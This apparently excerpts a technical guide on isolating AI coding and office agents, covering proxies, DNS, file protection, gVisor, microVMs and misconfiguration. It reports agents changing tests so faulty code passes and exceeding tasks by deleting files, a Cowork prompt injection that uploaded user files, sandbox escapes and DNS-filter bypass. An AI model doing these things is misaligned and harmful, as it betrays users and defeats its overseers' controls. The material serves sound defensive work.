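A network namespace gives a group of processes its own network devices, routes, firewall rules and port numbers, according to the Linux man-pages project's *network_namespaces(7)*. A new namespace contains only a loopback device, through which programs in that namespace can communicate. It has no route to the host, other jobs or the internet until somebody adds one, for example with a pair of virtual devices that act as a cable between two namespaces.

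Bubblewrap's `--unshare-all` option creates an empty network namespace for job 42. The script can still start a web server and connect to it at `localhost`, which some test suites need. It can't reach a server on the host's `localhost`, because the two namespaces have separate loopback devices. To check this, the operator can run `cat /proc/net/dev` inside the sandbox, which should list only `lo`, the loopback device.

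A connection that the launcher opened earlier stays in the old namespace and keeps working. The launcher must therefore close its network connections as well as its file handles before starting the untrusted code.

Job 42's agent can work without a network because the harness runs outside the sandbox and sends the prompts to the model. If the operator puts the whole harness in the sandbox, the sandbox has to allow connections to one destination, the model's provider.

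### A proxy with a list of allowed domains

A proxy is a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs. To give job 42 access to the Python package registry, the operator could keep the empty network namespace and add a proxy outside it. Anthropic describes this arrangement for containers, and Anthropic uses it in Claude Code's sandbox. It works in these steps:

1. The operator starts the proxy on the host. The proxy listens on a Unix socket, and the launcher mounts that socket's file in the sandbox.
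2. A relay program inside the sandbox listens on a `localhost` port and passes everything it receives to the socket.
3. The launcher sets the environment variables `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY`, which tell programs to use that port.
4. The package installer, `pip`, asks the proxy for a connection to `pypi.org`.
5. The proxy compares the name with its list. If the name is there, the proxy looks up the address, connects, and passes the encrypted data in both directions. Otherwise, it refuses.

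The socket works because a network namespace doesn't isolate Unix sockets that are bound to a file path. A virtual machine can use vsock instead, a direct channel between the machine and its host. If each job has its own socket, the proxy can also tell the jobs apart and apply a different list to each.

Some programs ignore the proxy variables, as the `fetch` function in Node.js does by default. In this design, their network requests fail because the sandbox has no other route out. If the sandbox also had a normal connection, untrusted code could bypass the proxy by ignoring the variables.

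#### Matching names

Domain rules need the same care as path prefixes. A check that a name ends in `example.com` would also accept `badexample.com`, which may belong to somebody else. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* defines three forms of rule for Codex:

| Rule | Matches `example.com` | Matches `api.example.com` |
|---|---|---|
| `example.com` | yes | no |
| `*.example.com` | no | yes |
| `**.example.com` | yes | yes |

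A deny rule always overrides an allow rule. Codex blocks commands from accessing the network by default, and its proxy is a separate setting that is also off by default. Turning on network access without the proxy therefore gives commands unrestricted access.

An empty allowlist must block every domain. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in which the runtime did not properly enforce its network limits when the user had configured no allowed domains, which could leave the network open. Version 0.0.16 fixed the bug. A test that tried to connect to a host with an empty allowlist would have found it.

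#### What the proxy can see

Most web traffic uses TLS encryption, so a simple proxy can read the requested hostname but not the contents, and it cannot verify that the hostname is accurate. Large hosting companies serve many sites from the same machines, which sometimes allows domain fronting, where code gives the proxy an allowed site's name and then requests a different site inside the encrypted connection.

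A proxy that decrypts the traffic can check the real destination and the contents. The operator must install the proxy's certificate in the sandbox so that programs accept the proxy as the other end of the connection. Some programs keep their own list of trusted certificates, so they may need separate configuration.

Decryption also lets the proxy restrict the type of request. Codex's cloud service can limit an agent to `GET`, `HEAD` and `OPTIONS`, which normally retrieve information, and block types such as `POST` that send it. This prevents ordinary uploads but not all leaks, because a `GET` request can carry data in the web address. At 2,000 bytes per address, leaking a 1 MB file would take 500 requests, which is slower than a single upload and easier to notice in the proxy's log.

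### Name lookups

Before a program connects to `pypi.org`, it normally asks a Domain Name System (DNS) resolver for the numerical address. If the resolver has no stored answer, it passes the question to a server that the domain's owner controls. Untrusted code can therefore send data to a domain's owner by putting the data in a name that the code looks up, even if the code never connects to anything, and the answer can carry data back.

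A firewall that blocks web traffic but permits DNS lookups leaves a slow connection to the outside. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, a Press Trust of India story published by Business Standard in September 2026, reports that an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's DNS filtering, and that OpenAI then restricted lookups to listed domains and record types.

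The proxy design avoids the problem by giving the sandbox no DNS resolver, so lookups inside it fail. The proxy looks up a name only after finding it on the allowlist. The operator should still be careful with wildcard rules, because a rule that allows all subdomains of a domain lets the code trigger lookups of any name it makes up under that domain.

An allowed domain name can also lead to a forbidden address, because the domain's owner chooses which address it resolves to and could choose one inside the operator's network. OpenAI's Codex looks up each name before allowing it and blocks the connection if the address is private or local, or if the lookup fails. But the owner can return a public address for the check and a private one when the program connects, an attack called DNS rebinding. OpenAI acknowledges that the check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

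This is a check-to-use race with hostnames instead of paths, and a similar remedy works. The proxy should look up the hostname once, check the address, and connect to that same address.

### Local sockets

A network rule may not cover local services that have their own network access. An SSH agent, for example, holds a user's keys and uses them on request through a Unix socket. Code with access to the socket can't read the keys but can have the agent use them to log in to a server. Code with access to Docker's control socket could start a container with a normal network connection.

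The namespaces set up for job 42 already hide the host's Unix sockets, and the operator should mount only the proxy's socket. Codex's proxy also blocks every Unix socket the user hasn't listed. On Linux, Claude Code needs an optional seccomp filter to block Unix sockets, so Anthropic tells users to check whether it is installed.

### Network access during setup only

Many jobs need the network only to install software. In OpenAI's cloud version of Codex, a setup script first runs with full internet access and any secrets it needs, such as a password for a private package registry. Codex then removes the secrets and starts the agent, by default without internet access.

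Disconnecting the network after setup separates it from material that might contain injected instructions, provided that the material arrives after the disconnection. For job 42, the operator should install the packages, disconnect the network, and only then unpack the customer's archive.

The setup phase is still exposed to malicious dependencies, because a package's installation script may run while both the network and the secrets are available. The script can also leave code behind. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* explains that Codex caches the result of setup and, for business customers, shares the cache among everyone with access to the environment. A malicious package could therefore affect a colleague's later task.

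Anthropic's cloud service for Claude Code also saves the files left by a setup script and reuses them for about seven days. Anthropic warns that installations fail if the environment's network access is set to "None", so a user can't use that setting alone to give setup full access and the agent none.

#### Installing packages without a network

The operator can also download packages in advance and give the job a read-only copy:

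```bash
# On a separate machine or in a separate sandbox, with a network
pip download --only-binary=:all: --dest /srv/wheels -r approved.txt

# In the job's sandbox, without a network
pip install --no-index --find-links /wheels \
  --target /work/42/lib -r /wheels/approved.txt
```

The operator copies the package list, `approved.txt`, into `/srv/wheels`, then mounts that directory at `/wheels`. `--only-binary=:all:` rejects packages that `pip` would have to build from source, because their build scripts could run during the download. `--no-index` stops the second command from trying to contact the registry. The script finds the installed packages if the launcher sets `PYTHONPATH` to `/work/42/lib`.

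The operator should supply the package list. If the job could request any package by name, the request would itself be an outgoing message. With a fixed list, the job fails if the archive needs a package that isn't on it. The harness can report the missing package's name to the operator, who can add it to the list and restart the job.

Allowing the registry's domain is more convenient, but some registries, such as npm's for JavaScript packages, accept uploads at the same address that serves downloads. A proxy that permits only downloads, or a read-only mirror that the operator controls, is safer.

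### When an allowed destination becomes the way out

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine. Its network rules had to allow connections to Anthropic's own service for the product to work. According to Anthropic, an outside researcher's report showed that these connections could leak a user's files.

A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and used the key to upload them to the attacker's file storage at Anthropic. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the list. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* describes the same attack, based on Anthropic's post.

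Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts requests to its service only if they carry the session's own credential, so code can't use somebody else's account. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell whether a request came from Cowork or from another customer. This puts the proxy closer to the untrusted code than it would be on the host, so it needs protection from changes by that code.

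Anthropic concludes that allowing a domain gives the code every function available there. A stricter rule can check more than the destination:

| What the proxy checks | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Connections to unlisted servers | Uploads to an attacker's account on an allowed service |
| Destination and account | Use of another party's account | Publishing or sharing data from the user's own account |
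| Destination, account and operation | Operations that the task doesn't need | Misuse of an operation that the task does need |

Anthropic's cloud service applies some of these checks to GitHub. The code in the virtual machine has only a limited credential. The proxy verifies it, replaces it with the user's real one, and refuses GitHub API requests for repositories outside the session. In 2025, Anthropic said that the proxy checked, for example, that the code pushed only to the configured branch. But according to the current documentation, the proxy does not limit which branches a push can update, so Anthropic advises users to set such limits on GitHub.

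If a proxy outside the sandbox holds the key and adds it to requests, the code can't steal the key, but it can still do whatever the key permits while the job runs. The operator should therefore use a key with few rights. On Anthropic's service, storing a key for a host also lets sessions reach that host, even if the network setting would otherwise block it. The network setting doesn't control access to GitHub or the user's enabled connectors either, so data can still leave when it is set to "None".

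### What the restrictions cost

The most obvious drawback is that an agent without a network can't install a missing package, read current documentation or test a program against a live service. The resulting errors can also be confusing. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer reports that tests couldn't reach a financial service despite the internet settings. Another user answers that Node's `fetch` needs the proxy variable. An agent might spend many steps trying to repair working code after such an error, so the harness should tell it what network access it has.

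Allowlists also tend to grow. When a command in Claude Code needs a new domain, the user can approve it, which adds the domain to the list for later commands. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users accepted about 93% of permission prompts. Each addition may be reasonable for the current task, but it stays on the list after the task ends.

Providers' ready-made lists of allowed domains save users from finding each one by trial and error, but they are broad. Codex's optional list for common dependencies has 71 domains, including `github.com` and `google.com`. Claude Code's cloud service gives new environments a default list of more than 100 entries. It includes `*.amazonaws.com`, `*.googleapis.com` and `*.r2.cloudflarestorage.com`, which cover storage services where anyone can open an account. Such a list blocks connections to unknown servers but does little against an attacker who rents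 storage from one of these companies.

In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) describes a policy for its own staff that allows expected domains, blocks certain others such as the text-sharing site `pastebin.com`, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Web searches use a stored index instead of live pages. The company logs the proxy's decisions and uses the log to see how often the rules interrupt work.

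An operator can use the proxy's log to add domains to an allowlist and to remove those that a type of job hasn't used for several weeks. If a job needs an unusual domain, the operator can allow it for that run only. For unattended jobs, the proxy should refuse unknown domains and record the refusal, since nobody is there to judge the request.

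## What a filesystem sandbox does not stop

Job 42 now runs in a disposable volume under its own account. It has no network access and can see little on the disk besides Python and the workspace. The code can still damage any files it is allowed to change, or leave behind a file that does harm when someone opens it elsewhere. It can also escape through a kernel bug or a mistake in the operator's configuration.

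### Harm inside the workspace

Suppose `sales.csv` has 1,200 rows, and the agent writes a script to remove duplicates. The script treats rows that name the same buyer as duplicates, so it deletes 300 repeat orders. The agent adds up the remaining 900 rows and writes the total to `summary.txt`. The sandbox allows every step, and the original archive is safe outside the volume, but the customer receives a wrong total.

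Zhong and colleagues count 76 reports in which the model pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files the user had asked it to archive. In another 50, it understood the task but went beyond it. Some agents changed the expected results in a project's tests so that faulty code would pass. The kernel can't distinguish such writes from useful ones, because both use the same system calls on the same files.

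Narrower write access helps a little. According to Anthropic, Claude Cowork lets the user share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The last mode prevents an agent from deleting a file, but the agent can still erase the file's contents.

Staging, as in YoloFS, holds changes back until the user accepts them. Backups are for damage that the user misses. In Zhong and colleagues' collection, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where this was known, and only later in 10%. Backups have to be out of the agent's reach and include copies from before the damage. If a nightly backup keeps only the latest copy, a file that the agent corrupts on Monday will have replaced the good copy by Tuesday morning.

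Neither staging nor backups can detect a wrong result. For job 42, the harness could compare the number of rows in the original file with the number included in the agent's total. A coding agent's work needs a similar check, in which the harness runs the project's tests from a copy the agent can't edit.

### Files that do harm after they leave the sandbox

The customer might ask for the results of job 42 as a spreadsheet. Many spreadsheet programs treat a CSV cell that begins with `=` as a formula, so text from a malicious archive could run as a formula on the computer of whoever opens the results. The harness can reject such cells before it exports the file.

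Even plain text can be harmful if another agent reads it. An instruction hidden in the archive could pass into `summary.txt` and from there to the customer's own assistant. Anthropic expects more such attacks as agents keep more files between sessions, because an agent that stores an injected instruction reloads it each time it starts.

The danger is greater in a software project, where ordinary tools run many of the files automatically:

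| File written in the workspace | What may run it outside the sandbox | When |
|---|---|---|
| Build script | The build tool | The developer builds the project |
| Git hook or setting | Git | The developer commits or checks for changes |
| Editor task or setting | The code editor | The developer opens the folder |
| Python interpreter in a virtual environment | An editor extension | The extension looks for interpreters |
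| Agent hook | The agent's harness | The next session starts |

Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, describe seven ways to escape the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's coding tool. In four of them, the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a program outside the sandbox later ran the file or took a command from it. The researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells a product that monitors for this and so benefits if the problem looks serious, but the vendors fixed five of the seven flaws.

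Google rated the two flaws in Antigravity as lower severity because an attacker first has to get the user to trust a malicious repository. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch them. The need for the user's trust is a real obstacle, but not a very reassuring one, because developers routinely open strangers' repositories.

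#### A settings file that did not exist yet

NVD's *CVE-2026-25725 Detail*, published in February 2026, describes a flaw of this kind in Claude Code. A project can have two settings files, and either can define hooks, commands that Claude Code runs at certain moments with the user's full rights. The Linux sandbox made one file read-only but protected the other, `settings.json`, only if that file existed when the sandbox started.

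If the file was missing, code in the sandbox could create it because its directory was writable. The next time the user started Claude Code, it would run the new file's hooks outside the sandbox. Version 2.1.2 fixed the flaw.

A read-only bind mount has to cover something that exists, so a launcher that protects a list of files can leave missing files unprotected. It can avoid this by creating an empty file for each missing one and covering that, or by making the whole directory read-only.

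Before version 2.5, Cursor had a related flaw that let an agent write to a project's Git settings and hooks. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), Git runs commands from these automatically, so the user did not have to do anything unusual to trigger them.

#### Protecting files and reviewing exports

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex makes `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` read-only, along with everything in them, even inside a writable workspace. If `.git is a file that points to a directory elsewhere, Codex protects that directory too. The documented protection covers `.codex` and `.agents` only if they already exist, so a user can create them empty before the session.

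An agent that can't write to `.git` can't commit its own work, because a commit changes files in that directory. The harness can make the commit itself after the user has looked at the changes, as long as it ignores any hooks the agent might have written.

Files that contain only settings also need protection. NVIDIA warns that overwriting an address in `~/.gitconfig` or `~/.curlrc` can redirect sensitive data to an attacker. Job 42 uses `/work/42` as its home directory, so any settings file it writes there disappears with the volume unless the harness exports it.

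Programs that read a workspace from outside the sandbox should treat its settings as untrusted input. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code acting on a project's files before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the simplest case, a hook in a freshly downloaded repository ran at startup. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the project's settings.

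A trust prompt helps less when an agent has changed a project the user already trusts. Somebody then has to review the changes, starting with the kinds of file in the table above. The developer can also build and test the agent's code in a new sandbox, but this only postpones the problem, because useful software eventually runs with real data and real permissions.

### The shared kernel

The host's kernel enforces a container's isolation. When a job opens a file, the kernel looks up the path in the job's mount namespace, checks the permissions and reads the disk. The same kernel does this for every other job and for the operator, so a kernel bug can remove the separation between them.

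The Dirty Pipe bug, disclosed in 2022, let an ordinary process overwrite files it was only allowed to read. On a server with that bug, code in job 42 could have altered the Python interpreter in `/usr`, even though the launch command mounts `/usr` read-only. Jobs 41 and 43 would then have run the altered interpreter.

The software that sets up containers can fail too. Rashidi describes a 2024 flaw in `runc`, the program many container systems use to start containers. `runc` left open a handle to a directory on the host, and a specially made container could use that handle to reach the host's files. Rashidi confirmed the flaw in the US vulnerability database.

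Installing updates promptly closes known holes, and a seccomp filter reduces how much of the kernel the code can reach. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) cites advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that these measures are generally not enough. The centre does not consider standard container isolation a strong security boundary by itself. It recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove privileges the job doesn't need.

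#### gVisor

gVisor puts a second kernel between the job and the host's. This kernel, called the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements most of Linux's system calls. If the script in job 42 opens `sales.csv`, this happens:

1. The script makes the usual system call.
2. gVisor intercepts the call before the host's kernel acts on it.
3. The Sentry resolves the path and checks the permissions, using its own code.
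4. If the Sentry needs data from the disk, it makes its own call to the host, from a short list of permitted calls.

The Sentry does not pass unusual system calls on to the host, so a bug in the host's code for one of them is much harder to reach. An attacker would first have to take over the Sentry and then find a second flaw in the host's code for one of the few calls the Sentry is allowed to make.

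#### Firecracker and other microVMs

A microVM is a virtual machine with almost everything optional left out. Firecracker, the best-known program for running microVMs, gives each one a processor, memory and a few simple devices, such as a disk and a network card. Job 42 would have its own Linux kernel inside the microVM, so code that exploited a bug like Dirty Pipe would gain control of that kernel but find nobody else's files in the machine. To escape the microVM, the code would need a flaw in Firecracker, in the processor, or in the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines.

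Firecracker doesn't share host directories with its microVMs, so the operator has to supply `/work/42` as a virtual disk. The harness should not mount this disk on the host afterwards to fetch `summary.txt`, because the untrusted code may have deliberately corrupted the filesystem metadata, which the host's kernel would have to parse. It is safer to have a new microVM read the disk and send out only that file.

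#### What the extra separation costs

| Boundary | Kernel that handles the job's system calls | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Container, bubblewrap or Landlock | The host's | Very little |
| gVisor | The Sentry | Slower system calls; some programs don't work |
| MicroVM | The machine's own | Startup time, memory, and a processor that supports virtual machines |

How much gVisor slows a job depends on how often the job calls the kernel. Suppose each call takes 5 microseconds longer. A script that reads one large file in 100 pieces would take half a millisecond longer. A build that opens 100,000 small files, with four calls for each, would take 2 seconds longer. Long calculations slow down very little because they seldom call the kernel.

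MicroVMs add delay mostly at startup. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, restoring a Firecracker machine from a snapshot took 120–700 ms, which matters little for a job that lasts several minutes. Memory may matter more. If each machine needed 128 MiB for its own kernel and background programs, 100 simultaneous jobs would use 12.5 GiB before doing any work.

These are illustrations, so an operator should time a typical job under each system before choosing. For job 42, which runs strangers' code beside other customers' data, either gVisor or a microVM is probably worth the overhead. Marchand and colleagues note that large providers typically use one or the other, while most open-source agents and developers' tools use plain Docker containers.

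### Anthropic's boundary for each product

Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of its three agent products:

| Product | Where the code runs | Boundary | What a compromised agent can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Anthropic's servers | gVisor container | Files from that session |
| Claude Code | A developer's computer | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | The local workspace |
| Claude Cowork | An office worker's computer | Full virtual machine | The folder that the user shared |

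On claude.ai, code from many customers runs on Anthropic's own machines, so the company has to protect its servers and isolate customers from one another. The container lasts for one session and has no access to the user's computer, which limits both the possible damage and what Claude can do there.

Claude Code needs the developer's files, shell and tools to be useful. Anthropic chose a lighter sandbox because it starts quickly and developers can usually judge a command for themselves.

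Anthropic doesn't expect Cowork's users to judge shell commands, so it wanted a boundary that never depends on their approval. The virtual machine can access only the shared folder and Claude's settings folder, and the user's passwords stay in the host's keychain.

Cowork's sandbox now contains less than it did in the first version, which ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether. Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host and kept only code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help find the fault. It also moved local MCP servers to the host, partly because some of them have to work with other programs there. Anthropic says that moving the agent loop hardly affected security. The MCP servers are a larger exception to the sandbox, since they now run like any other program the user installs.

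The virtual machine also hides Claude's activity from the security software that companies run on their employees' computers. Administrators can export event logs from Cowork afterwards, but Anthropic admits that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

Anthropic reports that gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machines held in all three products, while the parts it had written itself failed, including the proxy that allowed uploads to an attacker's account. This supports using established components, although the evidence covers only the flaws that people found and reported. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, praised the post because makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

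### Misconfiguration

Suppose a job fails because it can't reach a website. To find the cause, the operator adds `--share-net` to the launch command, which gives the sandbox access to the host's network, and then forgets to remove it. Job 42 runs as before, except that its code can now send `sales.csv` anywhere. Nothing fails, so the mistake can go unnoticed for months.

Marchand and colleagues, who include staff of the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the strongest models of 2025 reliably escaped from containers with common configuration mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, succeeded at least once on every task in their benchmark. The researchers had planted the weaknesses and used little monitoring, so the results don't show how likely escape is from a carefully configured container. In July 2026, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had disclosed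 repeated sandbox escapes by one of its models.

Research on agent sandboxes has largely overlooked mistakes by the person who writes the policy. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes a well-written policy, and none addresses such mistakes.

Some settings also do more than their names suggest. In its documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic gives two examples:

- If the user allows a command such as `curl` without a prompt, that rule also approves rerunning the command outside the sandbox.
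- If the user exempts `docker compose` from the sandbox, the agent can write the file that this command reads, and then run it with the user's full rights.

Before Claude Code 2.1.285, a project's settings could also let it retry commands outside the sandbox, even if the user had disabled such retries. Administrators can now enforce the sandbox centrally, which makes Claude Code ignore repository settings that would loosen it.

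The best protection is to test the sandbox automatically. The launcher can run a script like this one inside the sandbox after every change to the configuration:

```bash
fail() { echo "Sandbox check failed: $1" >&2; exit 1; }

[ "$(ls /work)" = "42" ]     || fail "unexpected directories in /work"
touch /work/42/probe         || fail "the workspace is not writable"
rm /work/42/probe
touch /usr/probe 2>/dev/null && fail "/usr is writable"
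[ -e /home/operator ]        && fail "the operator's files are visible"
grep -qvE '\||^ *lo:' /proc/net/dev && fail "a network device is present"
exit 0
```

The last check would have caught the forgotten `--share-net`. The operator should also run the script in deliberately weakened sandboxes to confirm that each check can fail. A second boundary helps with mistakes nobody thought to test for. If job 42's container runs inside its own virtual machine, an overly broad mount exposes the virtual machine's files, not the server's.

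### Strict sandboxes and approval prompts

The main practical objection to strict sandboxes is that people switch them off when they block legitimate work. On this view, it would be better to give the agent broad access and ask the user before each risky step.

Zhong and colleagues' reports give reason to doubt that prompts would do better. User review was a contributing factor in 105 of the 290 reports, and a poorly fitting sandbox in 41. These counts don't show which works better, because many harnesses leave the sandbox off by default, so more users see prompts than sandboxes. The 41 also include cases in which the sandbox was too permissive.

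In one example, a user asks Codex to replace a word in a file. Codex's approval prompt shows a dense line of shell script and offers to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. A user who accepts also approves later edits with that command, including ones unrelated to the task.

Anthropic's finding that users approved about 93% of prompts is weak evidence of inattention, because a perfectly attentive user would have approved more than 93% if 95% of the requests were harmless. Anthropic also reports that users paid less attention as they saw more prompts. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they interrupted the agent more often, so some had replaced one kind of supervision with another.

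Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to review commands, so the user doesn't have to answer some of the prompts. Anthropic reports that it blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and catches about 83% of overeager actions. If misses were independent, the chance of at least one in ten overeager actions getting through would be 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. Anthropic therefore recommends using auto mode with a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

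A sandbox that blocks legitimate work at least produces an error, whereas an approved command may do harm that nobody notices until the files are gone. It therefore makes sense to let the sandbox handle routine commands and prompt only for the few that need to cross its boundary, since users are more likely to read prompts that appear rarely. The objection still applies on a developer's laptop, where the developer may switch off a badly fitting sandbox within a week. In job 42, only the operator can switch the sandbox off, and the need to protect the customer's data is a good reason to leave it on.
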